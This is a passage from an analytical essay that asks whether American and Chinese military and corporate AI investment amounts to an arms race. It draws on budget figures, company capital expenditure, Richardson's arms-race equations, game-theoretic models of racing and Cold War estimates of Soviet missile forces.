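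Relabelling makes the growth even harder to interpret. DAWG replaces Replicator, a Biden-era programme to buy thousands of cheap drones quickly, so it is not entirely new (Breaking Defense, 2026). Jules Hurst, the Pentagon's acting comptroller, said that the armed services would carry out many of the office's programmes. Moving an army drone programme into DAWG's budget would enlarge the office without adding to the country's stock of drones. More than half of the $53.6 billion drone request would go to logistics and defences against drones, and the container platforms in it could be counted as ordinary supply equipment. Labels can also hide spending on AI. For example, the collaborative combat aircraft, an uncrewed jet designed to fly alongside piloted fighters, is in a separate $21 billion request that also covers munitions.

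Wallace was interested in what states spend each year, but the budget overview calls the $53.6 billion a "multi-year investment", so the Pentagon would not necessarily spend it all in 2027. Spread evenly over five years, it would come to less than $11 billion a year. In the American system, permission to spend money can also come well before the money is spent.

The published budget figures cannot be compared from year to year because they cover different things. The $5 billion for 2020 was for AI research, the $13.4 billion for 2026 was for autonomous systems, and the $102.5 billion for 2027 includes data centres and shipping containers. The growth rate in the first table instead compares Scharre's 2020 figure with his rough estimate in 2025 that AI took 1% of the Pentagon's budget. One per cent of $862 billion is $8.6 billion, up 72% in five years. Consumer prices rose by roughly 24% in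 that time, so real growth was about 7% a year. But "roughly 1%" could easily mean 0.8% or 1.2%, which would make real growth 2% or 11%. The 8% threshold falls inside that range, so we cannot tell whether the United States meets it, even on its own.

### What is known about Chinese spending

China publishes a total defence budget but no figure for military AI, and even the total is uncertain. China Daily gives the official budget for 2025 as 1.78 trillion yuan, or about $250 billion at that year's exchange rate, while SIPRI estimates that China spent $336 billion. SIPRI tries to count all government spending on military forces, including research and development, and has to estimate what the official budget omits.

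An uncertainty of that size is far larger than any plausible change in AI spending. If the Chinese military also devotes 1% of its budget to AI, it spends about $3.4 billion, and growth of 8% would add about $270 million in a year. The gap between the official budget and SIPRI's estimate is some 300 times larger than that increase. Even doubling or ending China's military AI spending would have no visible effect on the total.

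Procurement records partly solve this problem. Analysts can search the Chinese military's published tenders and contracts for AI-related items and add up their value. The total is a minimum because it leaves out secret purchases, and it depends on which items the analyst counts as AI. It is also less useful for measuring growth than size, because if purchasing offices publish fewer notices, recorded spending can fall even as true spending rises. This is a realistic concern in China, where SIPRI reports that a renewed campaign against corruption in military procurement led to the dismissal of several senior officials. The campaign does not seem to have held back total spending, but it could well change what officials publish.

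China's stated aim is to complete a comprehensive modernisation of its forces by 2035. This appears to be an absolute target in Huntington's sense, though it may conceal a relative one. The steady growth of China's total military spending fits a long modernisation plan better than a crash programme, but the published totals cannot rule out a crash programme for AI within that plan.

Missing data also make it easier to imagine a race. If the Pentagon cannot see China's AI budget, it could overestimate it, as American experts in the late 1950s overestimated how many missiles the Soviet Union had. It could also make the opposite mistake and assume that a programme with no published budget is small.

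### Adoption as the real contest

Scharre still rejects the phrase "arms race", but he now puts more weight on a different reason. In October 2025 he told the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez that the real competition was over which military could adopt AI successfully, and that this depended more on organisational culture than on spending. He argued that in most tactical revolutions, working out how to use the technology matters more than having the best version or having it first.

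AI can make a military a good deal more capable without much change in its own budget. A navy has to pay for each battleship it adds, but a defence ministry can copy a model at almost no cost. If the model is open-weight, the ministry can download it for free and pay only for the computers and staff to run it. Civilian investment also funds much of the development.

If the contest is mainly over adoption, however, low spending is weak evidence for Scharre's 2021 conclusion that there is no arms race. Huntington's definition, unlike Wallace's, includes races in quality, and adoption would be the natural place to look for one. Scharre's conclusion therefore depends on choosing Wallace's definition over Huntington's.

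By Wallace's definition, the United States and China are not in an arms race. Their total military spending fails the growth test, and it would fail even with a threshold of 6% instead of 8%, because American spending did not grow by 6% in any of the three years. For AI alone, the evidence is inconclusive. The United States may be starting an abnormal build-up in autonomous weapons, depending on what Congress does, but there is no public evidence that China is doing the same at the same time. Even evidence of rapid growth in China would not settle the matter, because many other countries are expanding their military AI too. *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment* (Bego 2026), a paper for the British think tank Chatham House, describes growing military AI industries in the European Union, Israel, South Korea, Britain and Ukraine. When asked about the drone request, a senior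 Pentagon officer pointed to the fighting in Ukraine, which any army can learn from.

Russia and Ukraine come closer than the United States and China to a race in these weapons. Ukraine raised its military spending by 20% in 2025, and SIPRI reports that Russia has rapidly expanded its use of drones, partly to make up for lost aircraft and armoured vehicles. Each side can see what the other fields and has reason to respond. But they are at war, and Huntington applied the term "arms race" only to peacetime. According to Scharre, most of the drones in Ukraine are also still remotely controlled, so this contest is only partly about AI.

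If Congress approved the fiscal 2027 request in full, spending on AI and autonomy would rise by $102.5 billion, or about 10% of the total military budget for 2026. That increase alone could bring growth in total military spending to roughly Wallace's benchmark before inflation. The size of the AI budget would then no longer be a reason to deny that the United States was racing. For this to be an arms race, China would still have to be arming at a similar pace, and a single year's increase would not satisfy the three-year rule for either country.

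## Company investment in AI and whether it counts as arming

Companies spend far more on AI than any armed force does. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta expect their capital expenditure for 2026 to total between $720 billion and $740 billion (Fitzgerald, *Follow the CAPEX*, 2026). That is about 72% of the Pentagon's budget for the year and more than twice SIPRI's estimate of China's entire military spending in 2025. Counting this money as spending on arms would make the growth test that American and Chinese military budgets failed very easy to pass.

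### The build-up since 2023

The table gives quarterly figures for those four companies and for Tencent, one of the largest Chinese investors in AI.

| Company | Capital expenditure, third quarter of 2026 | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | +118% |
| Google | $51.4 billion | +114% |
| Microsoft | About $45 billion | About +30% |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | +80% |
| Tencent | 81.4 billion yuan (about $11 billion) | +527% |

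The Microsoft figures are Fitzgerald's total minus the figures for the other three American companies. The Tencent figures come from Eastmoney's *腾讯第三季度资本开支同比增长超500% 国产算力链迎战略机遇期* (2026).

The American companies have kept up this pace for years. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in computing, added up the capital expenditure that Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and Google's parent company, Alphabet, reported in regulatory filings. It fitted a growth curve to the quarters from mid-2023 to the end of 2025 and found growth of 72% a year (90% confidence interval 66% to 78%). The four companies Fitzgerald counts spent about $250 billion in 2024, so $730 billion in 2026 would be growth of 71% a year.

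Spending has not slowed as forecasters expected. In December 2025, IEEE ComSoc's *Hyperscaler capex > $600 bn in 2026 a 36% increase over 2025* (2025) gave a common prediction of just over $600 billion in 2026 for five companies, and four of them alone now expect to spend at least $120 billion more than that. The same forecast tied roughly 75% of the money directly to AI. None of the companies discloses its share, and Amazon's spending also covers shops and warehouses. Its cloud division accounted for $51.1 billion of the $78.7 billion in the table. But if AI's share of the spending is rising, as seems likely, AI investment is growing faster than the totals.

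Chinese spending is smaller and less steady. Tencent's capital expenditure fell 24% in the third quarter of 2025, when chip supply was limiting its growth in mainland China, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Third-Quarter Profit Jumps 19% on Gaming, Advertising, and AI Gains*. The 527% rise therefore starts from a low base. Over two years, growth was about 118% a year, and some of that reflects the timing of payments. James Mitchell of Tencent told investors that payments had been abnormally high for two quarters and that prepayments would now fall, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027* (2026).

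Alibaba reported spending about 120 billion yuan ($17 billion) on AI and cloud infrastructure in the four quarters to September 2025. That is less than 25% of what Amazon spent in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Alibaba's chief executive said the company's plan to invest 380 billion yuan now seemed a bit conservative, according to Yicai Global's *Alibaba’s Quarterly Profit Halves on Heavy AI Investment, Consumer Subsidies*.

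Companies' chip holdings also show the gap. Epoch AI, which measures computing power in equivalents of one Nvidia H100 chip, estimates that the same five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Their share was 63% in early 2024, so the ratio of their holdings to everyone else's rose about 44% in less than two years. The estimate misses some owners, and it compares chips by their maximum speed, which real workloads don't always reach. It also doesn't show who uses the chips, and Chinese companies have rented computing power in other countries.

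The computing power used to train individual models has grown even faster. In 2024 Jaime Sevilla and Edu Roldán of Epoch AI estimated that, for the leading models, it had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. At that rate, it multiplies by 64 to 125 in three years, compared with a 26% increase at 8% a year.

### Applying the 8% rule to companies

Companies pass the 8% rule so easily that the rule is of very little use for assessing them. At 72% a year, spending grows fivefold in three years. Amazon and Google would score more than 13,000 on Wallace's index for the latest year, compared with 100 for two states arming at 10% each.

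Horn's method of comparing each party with a baseline works better. If the baseline is the four American companies' combined growth of 84%, only Amazon and Google were clearly expanding faster than normal in the third quarter of 2026. Meta was close to the baseline and Microsoft was far below it. The ranking is weak evidence because it covers a single quarter and because Fitzgerald reports that late deliveries of outside capacity led Microsoft to cut its planned spending for the year by $5 billion. Still, the comparison suggests that most of the growth is common to the industry.

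Another limit of the rule is that a company can fail it while its spending stays high. Mitchell expects Tencent's cash spending to fluctuate around its peak through 2027. Its growth would then be close to zero, so it would fail the test in a year when it was buying about as much computing power as ever.

It would also be fairer to compare capital expenditure with spending on weapons alone than with a whole defence budget, which includes wages, fuel and pensions that change slowly. But capital expenditure leaves out some of what companies have promised to pay for. At the end of September 2026 Google had $924 billion of future purchase commitments and a further $152 billion of leases and other obligations that had not yet begun. Meta owns only 20% of data centre projects in Louisiana and Texas with an expected cost of $41 billion, and will pay to lease them later.

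About 65% of Google's investment in technical infrastructure in the quarter went on servers and networking equipment. These generally have useful lives of six years, while navies kept battleships for much longer. Google will need to replace most of what it is buying now by about 2032, and Wallace would have classed that replacement spending as ordinary re-equipment.

### The case against calling it arming

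Heather Roff, then a researcher at the University of Cambridge, objected in 2019 that competition in research and adoption across whole economies "is not really an arms race". Mecklin introduced Roff's argument in *Dealing realistically with the artificial intelligence revolution* by noting that AI is many technologies and that most of their uses probably have nothing to do with war. On this view, the term "arms race" is doubtful however fast AI is growing, because most of that growth is not in arms.

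In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre compared AI to electricity and the internal combustion engine, general-purpose technologies with uses across the whole economy. He expected the larger advantages of AI to come from productivity and health care, and argued that adding private investment to the military total would weaken the case for an arms race, since most of that investment is not in weapons. CEPA's James Lewis similarly compared AI to the internet, which changed a great deal without anyone calling its spread an arms race.

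The companies' statements to investors fit this account. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, justified the spending by predicting that its cloud division would grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028 and could reach a trillion dollars of revenue within five to ten years. Fitzgerald, who counts mentions of "superintelligence", recorded none by Amazon or Google that quarter. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said that its new infrastructure was mainly for launching AI businesses.

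The companies also have paying customers. CFi.CN's *阿里腾讯百度三季报印证AI云爆发 AI基建成核心驱动力* (2026) reported that Alibaba's cloud revenue from outside customers rose by 64%, Tencent's cloud revenue by 35% and Baidu's revenue from AI cloud infrastructure by 94%.

Companies are also more constrained by money than governments at peace. A company that spends more than it takes in must eventually earn the money back or persuade someone to lend it more. The four American companies' free cash flow, the money left after capital expenditure, was $62 billion over the year to September 2026, down 70% from a year earlier. It was negative for Amazon, Google and Meta in the latest quarter. Tencent's was −69.1 billion yuan, although it would have been positive without prepayments for computing power, according to ifeng's *资本开支暴涨528%！腾讯继续加码AI，WorkBuddy登顶国内AI用量第一* (2026). If customers stopped paying, a company's investment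 would fall even if every rival kept building.

Competitors in AI even supply each other. Anthropic, for example, uses computing power from Amazon and Google, which both offer models that compete with its own. Greece, by contrast, would have been unlikely to rent a dreadnought to the Ottoman Empire during their naval race.

These arguments are convincing about the purpose of the investment but weaker about its effects, as Scharre's own history illustrates. He notes that Europe's share of world manufacturing rose from about a quarter in 1790 to 62% in 1900, and that by 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled over 80% of the world's land surface. Most of the factories behind that expansion were commercial. A general-purpose technology may therefore matter more to military power than any weapon, even if nobody built it for military use.

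In CNAS's *The Algorithms of August* (2018), the political scientist Michael Horowitz accepted the same premise, that AI was a general-purpose technology with a blurry line between civilian and military uses. He drew the opposite conclusion, that there would be many AI arms races as countries and violent groups each developed their own algorithms.

### The case for calling it arming

Commercial AI can do some military work with little or no modification. Cyber operations and intelligence are the clearest cases, because the information they use is already digital. Scharre told Rodriguez that AI adoption would probably be fastest in cyberwarfare, which lacks the logistics that slow physical war.

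A cryptography result from September 2026 shows how readily commercial AI resources can be used for codebreaking. RSA encryption is secure only as long as nobody can factor a very large number into its two primes. The public record for factoring numbers of this kind had stood at 829 bits since 2020. PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026) reports that it was then broken twice in 16 days. Eric Lu of the company Cognition reached 862 bits with its coding agent Devin, and Stephen Weis of Anthropic reached 896 bits with Claude. The agents adapted existing open-source software to run on graphics processors, the chips used in AI data centres, and ran it on machines that would otherwise have been idle. Weis said that many organisations with large fleets of these chips could now break 1,024-bit keys.

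The models and machines in this case were commercial, but intelligence agencies have been breaking codes for centuries. A data centre that serves office workers could in principle also be used to attack an old encryption key. But the direct military value of the result is modest. Most modern systems use keys of at least 2,048 bits, which are vastly harder to factor, and publishing the record gives anyone with an older key a reason to replace it.

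Armed forces also buy from AI companies. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that the data company Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion, and that Scale, which prepares data for training AI, received a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022. Even if paid in one year, the full $10 billion would be less than 2% of what the four largest investors expect to spend in 2026.

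Governments treat the chips as strategic goods. The United States began restricting China's access to advanced chips under President Biden. Transformer reports that this was partly because of a belief that the first country to build artificial general intelligence would gain irreversible dominance. The restrictions have since tightened. The law firm Morrison Foerster reported that a rule in force since 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, wherever the centres are. A government doesn't normally check who rents a foreign company's computers unless it thinks the computers have military or political value. Tencent's Lau said that the American restrictions would slow AI down but that the Chinese supply chain would catch up, according to Caixin's *腾讯投入AI拉低利润 算力投入持续至2028年* (2026).

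### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic concerns who controls a commercial model once a military wants to use it. Anthropic sought assurances that the armed forces would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court voted two to one on 25 September 2026 to uphold the designation, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026).

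The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In August, a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

The dispute partly supports the case for arming. Neither side denied that a model sold to the public could go into a weapon, and the Pentagon thought unrestricted use important enough to fight over in court. But the dispute also shows that American companies' computing power is not automatically available to the American government. The government wanted to use one of the world's strongest models on its own terms, Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon responded with a measure that pushes the company out of military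 supply. Anyone who counts Anthropic's resources as American military strength has to explain why the Pentagon could not simply use them.

AI data centres can be compared to American car factories before the Second World War. Those factories were an enormous military asset, but Ford's rising car sales in the 1920s did not mean that the United States was arming. The factories became part of the build-up when the government directed them to military production, and in 1942 they stopped making cars for civilians and turned to tanks and aircraft. Converting a data centre could be much faster, since the same chips can run a different program within minutes, but the government would still need control of it, trained people and a secure connection to its own systems.

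By this standard, most company investment is not arming. Companies are not arming against each other, because a new data centre gives Google no means of using force against Meta. Between the United States and China, the investment adds to what each country could turn into military power, much as treasure did in Huntington's account of the seventeenth century. It becomes arming when armed forces buy the models, reserve the computing power or build their own data centres. The $46 billion that the Pentagon requested for AI infrastructure therefore fits the definition better than the far larger sum that Amazon and its competitors are spending.

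### Other kinds of race

If most of the investment is not arming, another model of competition might describe it better. Three have been proposed, and each has consequences one would not expect from an arms race.

| Kind of race | What the competitors want | What it predicts that an arms race does not |
|---|---|---|
| Geopolitical innovation race | Wealth, status and security together | Rivals cooperate on research and standards while they compete |
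| Patent race | A prize for whoever is first | Spending drops once someone wins |
| Latent arms race | Chips, computing power, talent and other resources | Governments fight over supplies even if military budgets grow normally |

In an article in the journal *Geopolitics*, Stefka Schmid, Daniel Lambach, Carlo Diehl and Christian Reuter analysed 34 strategy papers from China, the United States and the European Union and proposed the concept of a geopolitical innovation race. PEASEC's *Arms Race or Innovation Race?* summarises the article. Diehl (not the Diehl behind the 8% rule) and Lambach had already argued in *(K)ein „AI Arms Race“?* (2022) that the competition was clearly visible but was not a classic arms race.

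In *Das gefährliche Bild des „KI-Wettrüstens“*, Schmid, Diehl and Reuter identify four features that distinguish AI competition from an arms race. The payoffs are uncertain, so one side's gain need not be the other's loss. The competitors are networks of companies, universities and ministries, whereas in an arms race they are states acting as single units. Governments want prosperity and prestige as well as security. They also leave the meaning of "AI" open, describing it more often as a key technology for society and the economy than as a weapon.

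This describes the mixture of motives well, but it is hard to imagine evidence against it, since a new export ban and a new research partnership would both fit. Its most distinctive prediction, cooperation between rivals, has only weak support. PEASEC concedes in its summary that governments rarely use their opportunities to cooperate across borders. Chatham House also warns that growing defence investment could lead countries to build incompatible "sovereign" AI systems, which would leave less to cooperate on. The evidence is also limited because strategy papers record how governments want others to see their policies, and many of those that Schmid and colleagues cite date from 2017 to 2021.

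The patent race comes from economics, where it describes companies competing to make an invention that only the first can patent. EA Forum's *AI race* applies the same winner-take-all structure to AI. A simple version shows how much such a race can cost. Suppose two companies compete for a prize worth *V*, and each one's chance of winning is its share of their combined spending. If they spend *x* and *y*, the first company's expected profit is:

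profit = *V* × *x* / (*x* + *y*) − *x*

Each company raises its spending until another dollar would increase its expected winnings by only a dollar. Two equal companies competing for a prize worth *V* each spend *V*/4, or half the prize in total. Four equal companies spend three-quarters of it in total. Spending depends on the size of the prize and the number of competitors, not on fear of attack.

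The decisiveness of a small lead also matters. If the chance of winning depends on the square of each company's spending, so that a small lead counts for more, two companies will together spend as much as the prize is worth. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models states racing to deploy a dangerous military technology and finds that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, because each state trades safety against speed.

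Models of this kind can have unexpected results. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) showed that a leader can sometimes avoid a race by sharing other discoveries with a laggard that agrees to give up one kind of technology. Helping a rival would normally seem reckless in an arms race. *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* (Harris School of Public Policy, 2026), published by UChicago News, describes a model of AI companies by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn. In their model, giving companies more resources can improve safety when there are few companies, because the extra money lets them spend on safety as well as on new capabilities.

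AI markets don't look much like a patent race. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu all increased their cloud revenue in the same quarter, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all sell leading models. There may still be a single prize in the future, such as a system that improves itself so quickly that nobody can catch up, and some companies may be spending in the hope of winning it. But a company can also make money by coming second, so present spending can be explained without that hope.

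*AI and the Logic of Arms Racing* (2026), a University of Chicago thesis, offers the model closest to an ordinary arms race. It divides arms races into three forms by what is at stake. Conventional races are over weapons that forces can deploy, and existential races are over the survival of a nation or regime. Latent races are over what a country would need to make weapons later, including semiconductors, computing power, industrial capacity, talent and natural resources. The thesis places AI competition in all three forms, but mainly in the latent one.

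Based on historical case studies, the thesis associates latent races most closely with paths to war. It predicts that conventional races may end in anything from escalation to stalemate and that existential races can encourage cooperation. The danger in a latent race would come from competition over the means of making weapons, before the weapons themselves accumulate. Most research on arms races focuses on that accumulation, and an analyst who watched only military budgets would miss the earlier danger.

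Of the three models, this one best explains why Washington restricts chips while China's military budget grows at its usual pace. But the model is too broad. Talent and industrial capacity are useful for almost everything, so any two countries with growing economies could be in a latent arms race without their governments knowing it. A stricter version would count only resources that are scarce and that governments restrict for military reasons, which would include advanced chips but exclude most software engineers. Even then, a latent arms race would not meet political scientists' usual definition of an arms race, because neither side has to add any military force.

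### Finish lines and leaking knowledge

In *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026), the American law professors Arbel and Tokson reject the idea of a race altogether. They mainly dispute the claim that the United States must avoid regulating AI or lose to China. They argue that a race needs a finish line and that AI has none. The space race ended with a Moon landing, but countries can keep improving military AI indefinitely. A country could win a lasting victory only by conquering its rival, destroying the rival's ability to do AI research or threatening it into permanent submission.

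This is a good objection to the patent race and to the everyday meaning of "race", but it does not affect the political science concept, because none of the definitions from Huntington to Wallace mentions an end point. Germany's land race with France slackened in the 1890s without either side reaching an end point, and the Soviet Union and the United States could always have built another missile. Arbel and Tokson in effect accept this when they write that superpower arms races have not given the leader enormous long-term influence. AI competition would be quite a typical arms race in this respect.

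They also argue that knowledge spreads between companies, so a leader who speeds up also speeds up its competitors. Google published the design of the transformer, the basis of current language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model to work through problems at length before answering, and disclosed little about how it worked. The release still showed that the approach was worth pursuing, and DeepSeek released its own version, R1, four months later. Competitors can also train their models on a leader's outputs, a practice called distillation. Anthropic documented more than 16 million exchanges with its models through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed them to three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

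These examples show that leads in AI models are short, but the best Chinese models were still some months behind the best American ones in December 2026. A country that moves ahead again each time it is caught still has the better model most of the time. How much a short lead matters depends on what it is used for. Four months would make little difference to a tank force that takes a decade to re-equip, but it could be ample time to find and exploit flaws in a rival's computer networks before the rival has a model that can find them.

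Leaks are also compatible with an arms race and may even help sustain one, because a laggard that could not copy its rival might give up, ending the race. Germany adopted recoilless artillery six years after France, yet the two are still considered to have been competing. Leaks do weaken the commercial reason for paying to be first. If every discovery reached competitors within months and was all that customers paid for, companies would have little reason to spend $730 billion in a year. They may expect their leads to last longer than Arbel and Tokson do, or expect to profit mainly from the data centres, which competitors cannot copy.

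Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that some knowledge does not spread easily. They give the examples of stealth aircraft and extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process for making the most advanced chips, where leaders have kept their advantage for decades through capital investment and manufacturing skill that is hard to write down. They treat these as exceptions and argue that o1 moved the contest away from computing power and towards algorithms, where Chinese laboratories could innovate. But AI depends on chips made by this process, and the large American companies' share of the world's AI computing power kept rising for at least a year after o1 appeared. Although DeepSeek could reproduce a method in four months, Tencent could not get enough chips in 2025 even with plenty of money to spend.

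## The action-reaction model and how it has been tested

Rapid growth in spending is an arms race only if each side is reacting to the other. The standard mathematical model of this action-reaction process comes from Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist who studied the causes of war. Researchers have since tried to fit his model to the budgets of many pairs of rivals, mostly without success.

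### Richardson's equations

Let *x* and *y* be the armaments of two states. Richardson supposed that they change over time as follows:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The left side of the first equation is how fast the first state is adding armaments. The term *ky* is its reaction to its rival. The more armaments the rival has, the faster the state arms, and *k* measures how strongly it responds. The term −*ax* is fatigue, which slows arming because of the cost of the forces the state already has. The constant *g* is grievance, a pressure to arm that would persist even if the rival had no weapons. A negative *g* means goodwill. In the second equation, *l*, *b* and *h* play the same roles for the other state. *The impact of hostility on the stability of an arms race model* describes *k* and *l* as mutual fear, and *a* and *b* as "internal brakes".

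Armaments stop changing when both right-hand sides equal zero, which happens when:

x = (bg + kh) / (ab − kl) and y = (ah + lg) / (ab − kl)

The two states settle at these levels only if the product of their fatigue coefficients, *ab*, exceeds the product of their reaction coefficients, *kl*. If *kl* is larger and both states have grievances, their armaments grow without limit.

Suppose both grievances are 10 and both fatigue coefficients are 1. If both reaction coefficients are 0.5, *kl* is 0.25 and each state's arms level settles at 15/0.75, or 20. If both reaction coefficients are 1.5, *kl* is 2.25 and the arms levels never settle. The table shows each state's arms level over time, starting with no weapons and treating one unit of time as a year.

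| Years from the start | Each state's armaments, reaction 0.5 | Each state's armaments, reaction 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.6 | 34.4 |
| 4 | 17.3 | 128 |
| 6 | 19.0 | 382 |
| 10 | 19.9 | 2,948 |

Stability depends on the product of the two states' reaction coefficients, so a state that reacts weakly can keep the race stable even if its rival reacts strongly. With coefficients of 1.5 and 0.5, the race settles, but at the much higher levels of 100 and 60. Grievances affect where a stable race settles but not whether it is stable.

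The model also shows that growth tests can miss states' reactions to each other. In the stable example, each state settles at 20 but would settle at 10 without any reaction, so half of its final armaments are a response to the other. Because their forces stop growing at 20, the pair would then fail the 8% rule. A runaway race can fail it too. With reaction coefficients of 1.05, armaments would grow indefinitely, but eventually by only about 5% a year.

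To test the equations, researchers must first decide what *x* and *y* are. They could be yearly spending, the stock of weapons or the number of warheads, and Richardson did not specify which. Smith, in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, calls this both a strength and a weakness. The ambiguity let researchers apply the model in many settings, but they cannot estimate it without adding their own interpretation, so a failed test may only mean that the interpretation was wrong.

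### Whether arming is the best choice

Richardson said his equations described what people would do if they did not stop to think. Game theorists instead assume that each government chooses deliberately, taking into account what the other might do. In the simplest version, two states each either arm or show restraint, which gives four possible outcomes. The table ranks them for one state, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

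| Outcome for the state | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| It arms and its rival does not | 4 | 3 |
| Neither arms | 3 | 4 |
| Both arm | 2 | 2 |
| Its rival arms and it does not | 1 | 1 |

In a prisoner's dilemma, each state does better by arming, whatever its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival doesn't arm, and 2 instead of 1 if the rival does. Both states therefore arm, although both would prefer that neither did. A promise of restraint doesn't help unless someone can verify and enforce it, or the states expect to face the same choice again and can punish cheating later.

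In an assurance game, each side prefers restraint if the other restrains itself, and arms only because it fears the other won't. If the numbers measure how much a state values each outcome, it should restrain itself whenever it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same. Inspections and visible gestures can be enough to stop such a race. The assurance game is closer to Richardson's idea of reaction than the prisoner's dilemma is, because a state's best choice depends on what its rival does. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a state arms even if it is certain its rival will not.

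Glaser's idea of suboptimal arming applies when a government misjudges which game it is in. In an assurance game, a state that arms when its rival would have shown restraint makes itself less safe, because it gives the rival a reason to arm too. Political scientists would still call the result an arms race, whether or not arming was wise.

Katja Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, uses "arms race" differently, for a situation in which going fast is the best selfish move. She accepts that many people are building AI very fast and say they are racing, but argues that none of this shows that speed serves their interests. Chess champions could play each other fiercely at an event where all the prizes were for checkers, and they would be making a mistake. Her main comparison is with cities that hurry to pull wooden horses through their gates before their enemies do, without knowing whether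 the horses hold treasure or soldiers. A neighbouring city pulling in a horse does not by itself give a city reason to want the biggest one.

The distinction matters to Grace because people use the supposed race to justify imposing great risks on others and giving up on agreements with rivals they presume are set on winning. Both arguments hold only if the incentives are those of a race.

What a developer can expect from racing depends on the value of winning, the value of coming second, and the chance of catastrophe. In an invented example, winning is worth 100 to a developer, coming second is worth 40, and a catastrophe leaves everyone with nothing. If two equal developers both race, each has an even chance of winning, so each expects 70, the average of 100 and 40, multiplied by the chance of avoiding catastrophe.

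- If racing carries a 20% risk of catastrophe, it is worth 56. A developer that slows down alone, comes second and cuts the risk to 10% gets 36, so racing pays.
- If racing carries a 50% risk, it is worth 35, and slowing down to cut the risk to 10% is slightly better.
- If the rival's speed keeps the risk at 40% anyway, slowing down alone is worth only 24, and racing pays again.

Grace raised these considerations in an earlier TIME essay (2023), including how much a slower pace improves safety, whether second place is a small loss or a disaster, and how others respond. The third case is the hardest for her, because a developer can believe that racing is very dangerous and still find it the better choice. Even then, both developers would do much better if they both slowed down. If slowing down cut the risk to 10%, each would have an expected payoff of 63.

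Her argument shows only that fast development is not evidence of racing incentives. Others make the stronger claim that racing is a mistake. In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosopher Leonard Dung and a colleague argue that supporters of a race to artificial general intelligence underestimate the risks, overestimate the private benefits and neglect the alternatives. *The Selfish Moratorium* summarises a 2026 paper by Roussel and colleagues, who argue that self-interest alone could lead countries to support a moratorium on superintelligence. It also quotes the American Enterprise Institute making the usual reply, that a moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

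Much of this disagreement is about what governments want. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* points out that a race can leave both sides worse off in absolute terms even if one gains power over the other. A government that cares mainly about its position relative to its rival may accept that outcome, and its payoffs then look more like those of a prisoner's dilemma. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* treats nuclear arming as the classic example of that game and denies that AI has the same payoffs.

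### Forecasts of Soviet missiles

Most people who describe arms races as action and reaction have the Cold War in mind. In a common version, Washington overestimated Soviet plans, built too much, and so provoked Moscow into building more. The nuclear strategist Albert Wohlstetter attacked this account in *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (1974). He compared American defence secretaries' forecasts of Soviet forces from the 1960s with what the Soviet Union later built, and found that most of the forecasts had been too low.

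Declassified intelligence estimates from the period were sometimes too high and sometimes too low. The table uses figures for intercontinental missile launchers from Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*.

| Date of estimate | Forecast | What the Soviet Union had |
|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | Up to 500 by mid-1961 | 4 |
| June 1961 | Up to 400 by mid-1964 | 209 |
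| October 1963 | 400 to 700 by 1969 | 858 |
| October 1964 | 400 to 700 by mid-1970 | 1,371 |
| October 1965 | 500 to 1,000 by mid-1975 | 1,601 |

The CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development, 1960-72* concludes that the underestimates of the 1960s were about as large as the earlier overestimates in number of launchers, but much smaller as a share of the Soviet force. Analysts in the 1960s assumed that Soviet leaders wanted only enough missiles to deter an attack, and did not expect them to match the American total.

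Wohlstetter concluded that officials made both overestimates and underestimates, and that "neither misestimate entails expanding budgets or military adventurism". Gray cited Wohlstetter in 1982 when questioning the term "arms race".

The forecasts are good evidence against the claim that American planners always exaggerated. They are weaker evidence against the idea that the two sides reacted to each other, because they show what Americans expected and not what either side did about it. Wohlstetter also wrote near the end of the period when estimates were low. Podvig (2008) reports in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* that some later projections had the Soviet Union deploying as many as 14,000 warheads on its land-based missiles by the mid-1980s. According to Garthoff, all its intercontinental weapons carried 10,700 warheads in 1990.

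In Garthoff's figures for total forces, the Soviet buildup looks like a delayed reaction to the American one. From 1963 to 1967 the United States added 1,060 missiles and bombers to its strategic forces, and from 1968 to 1972 the Soviet Union added 1,050. The United States had stopped adding launchers by then, which some Americans later described as restraint, but it was fitting its missiles with several warheads each. In 1980 it still had 9,200 warheads to the Soviet Union's 6,000. A count of launchers therefore shows only the Soviet Union building after 1967, although both sides were adding warheads.

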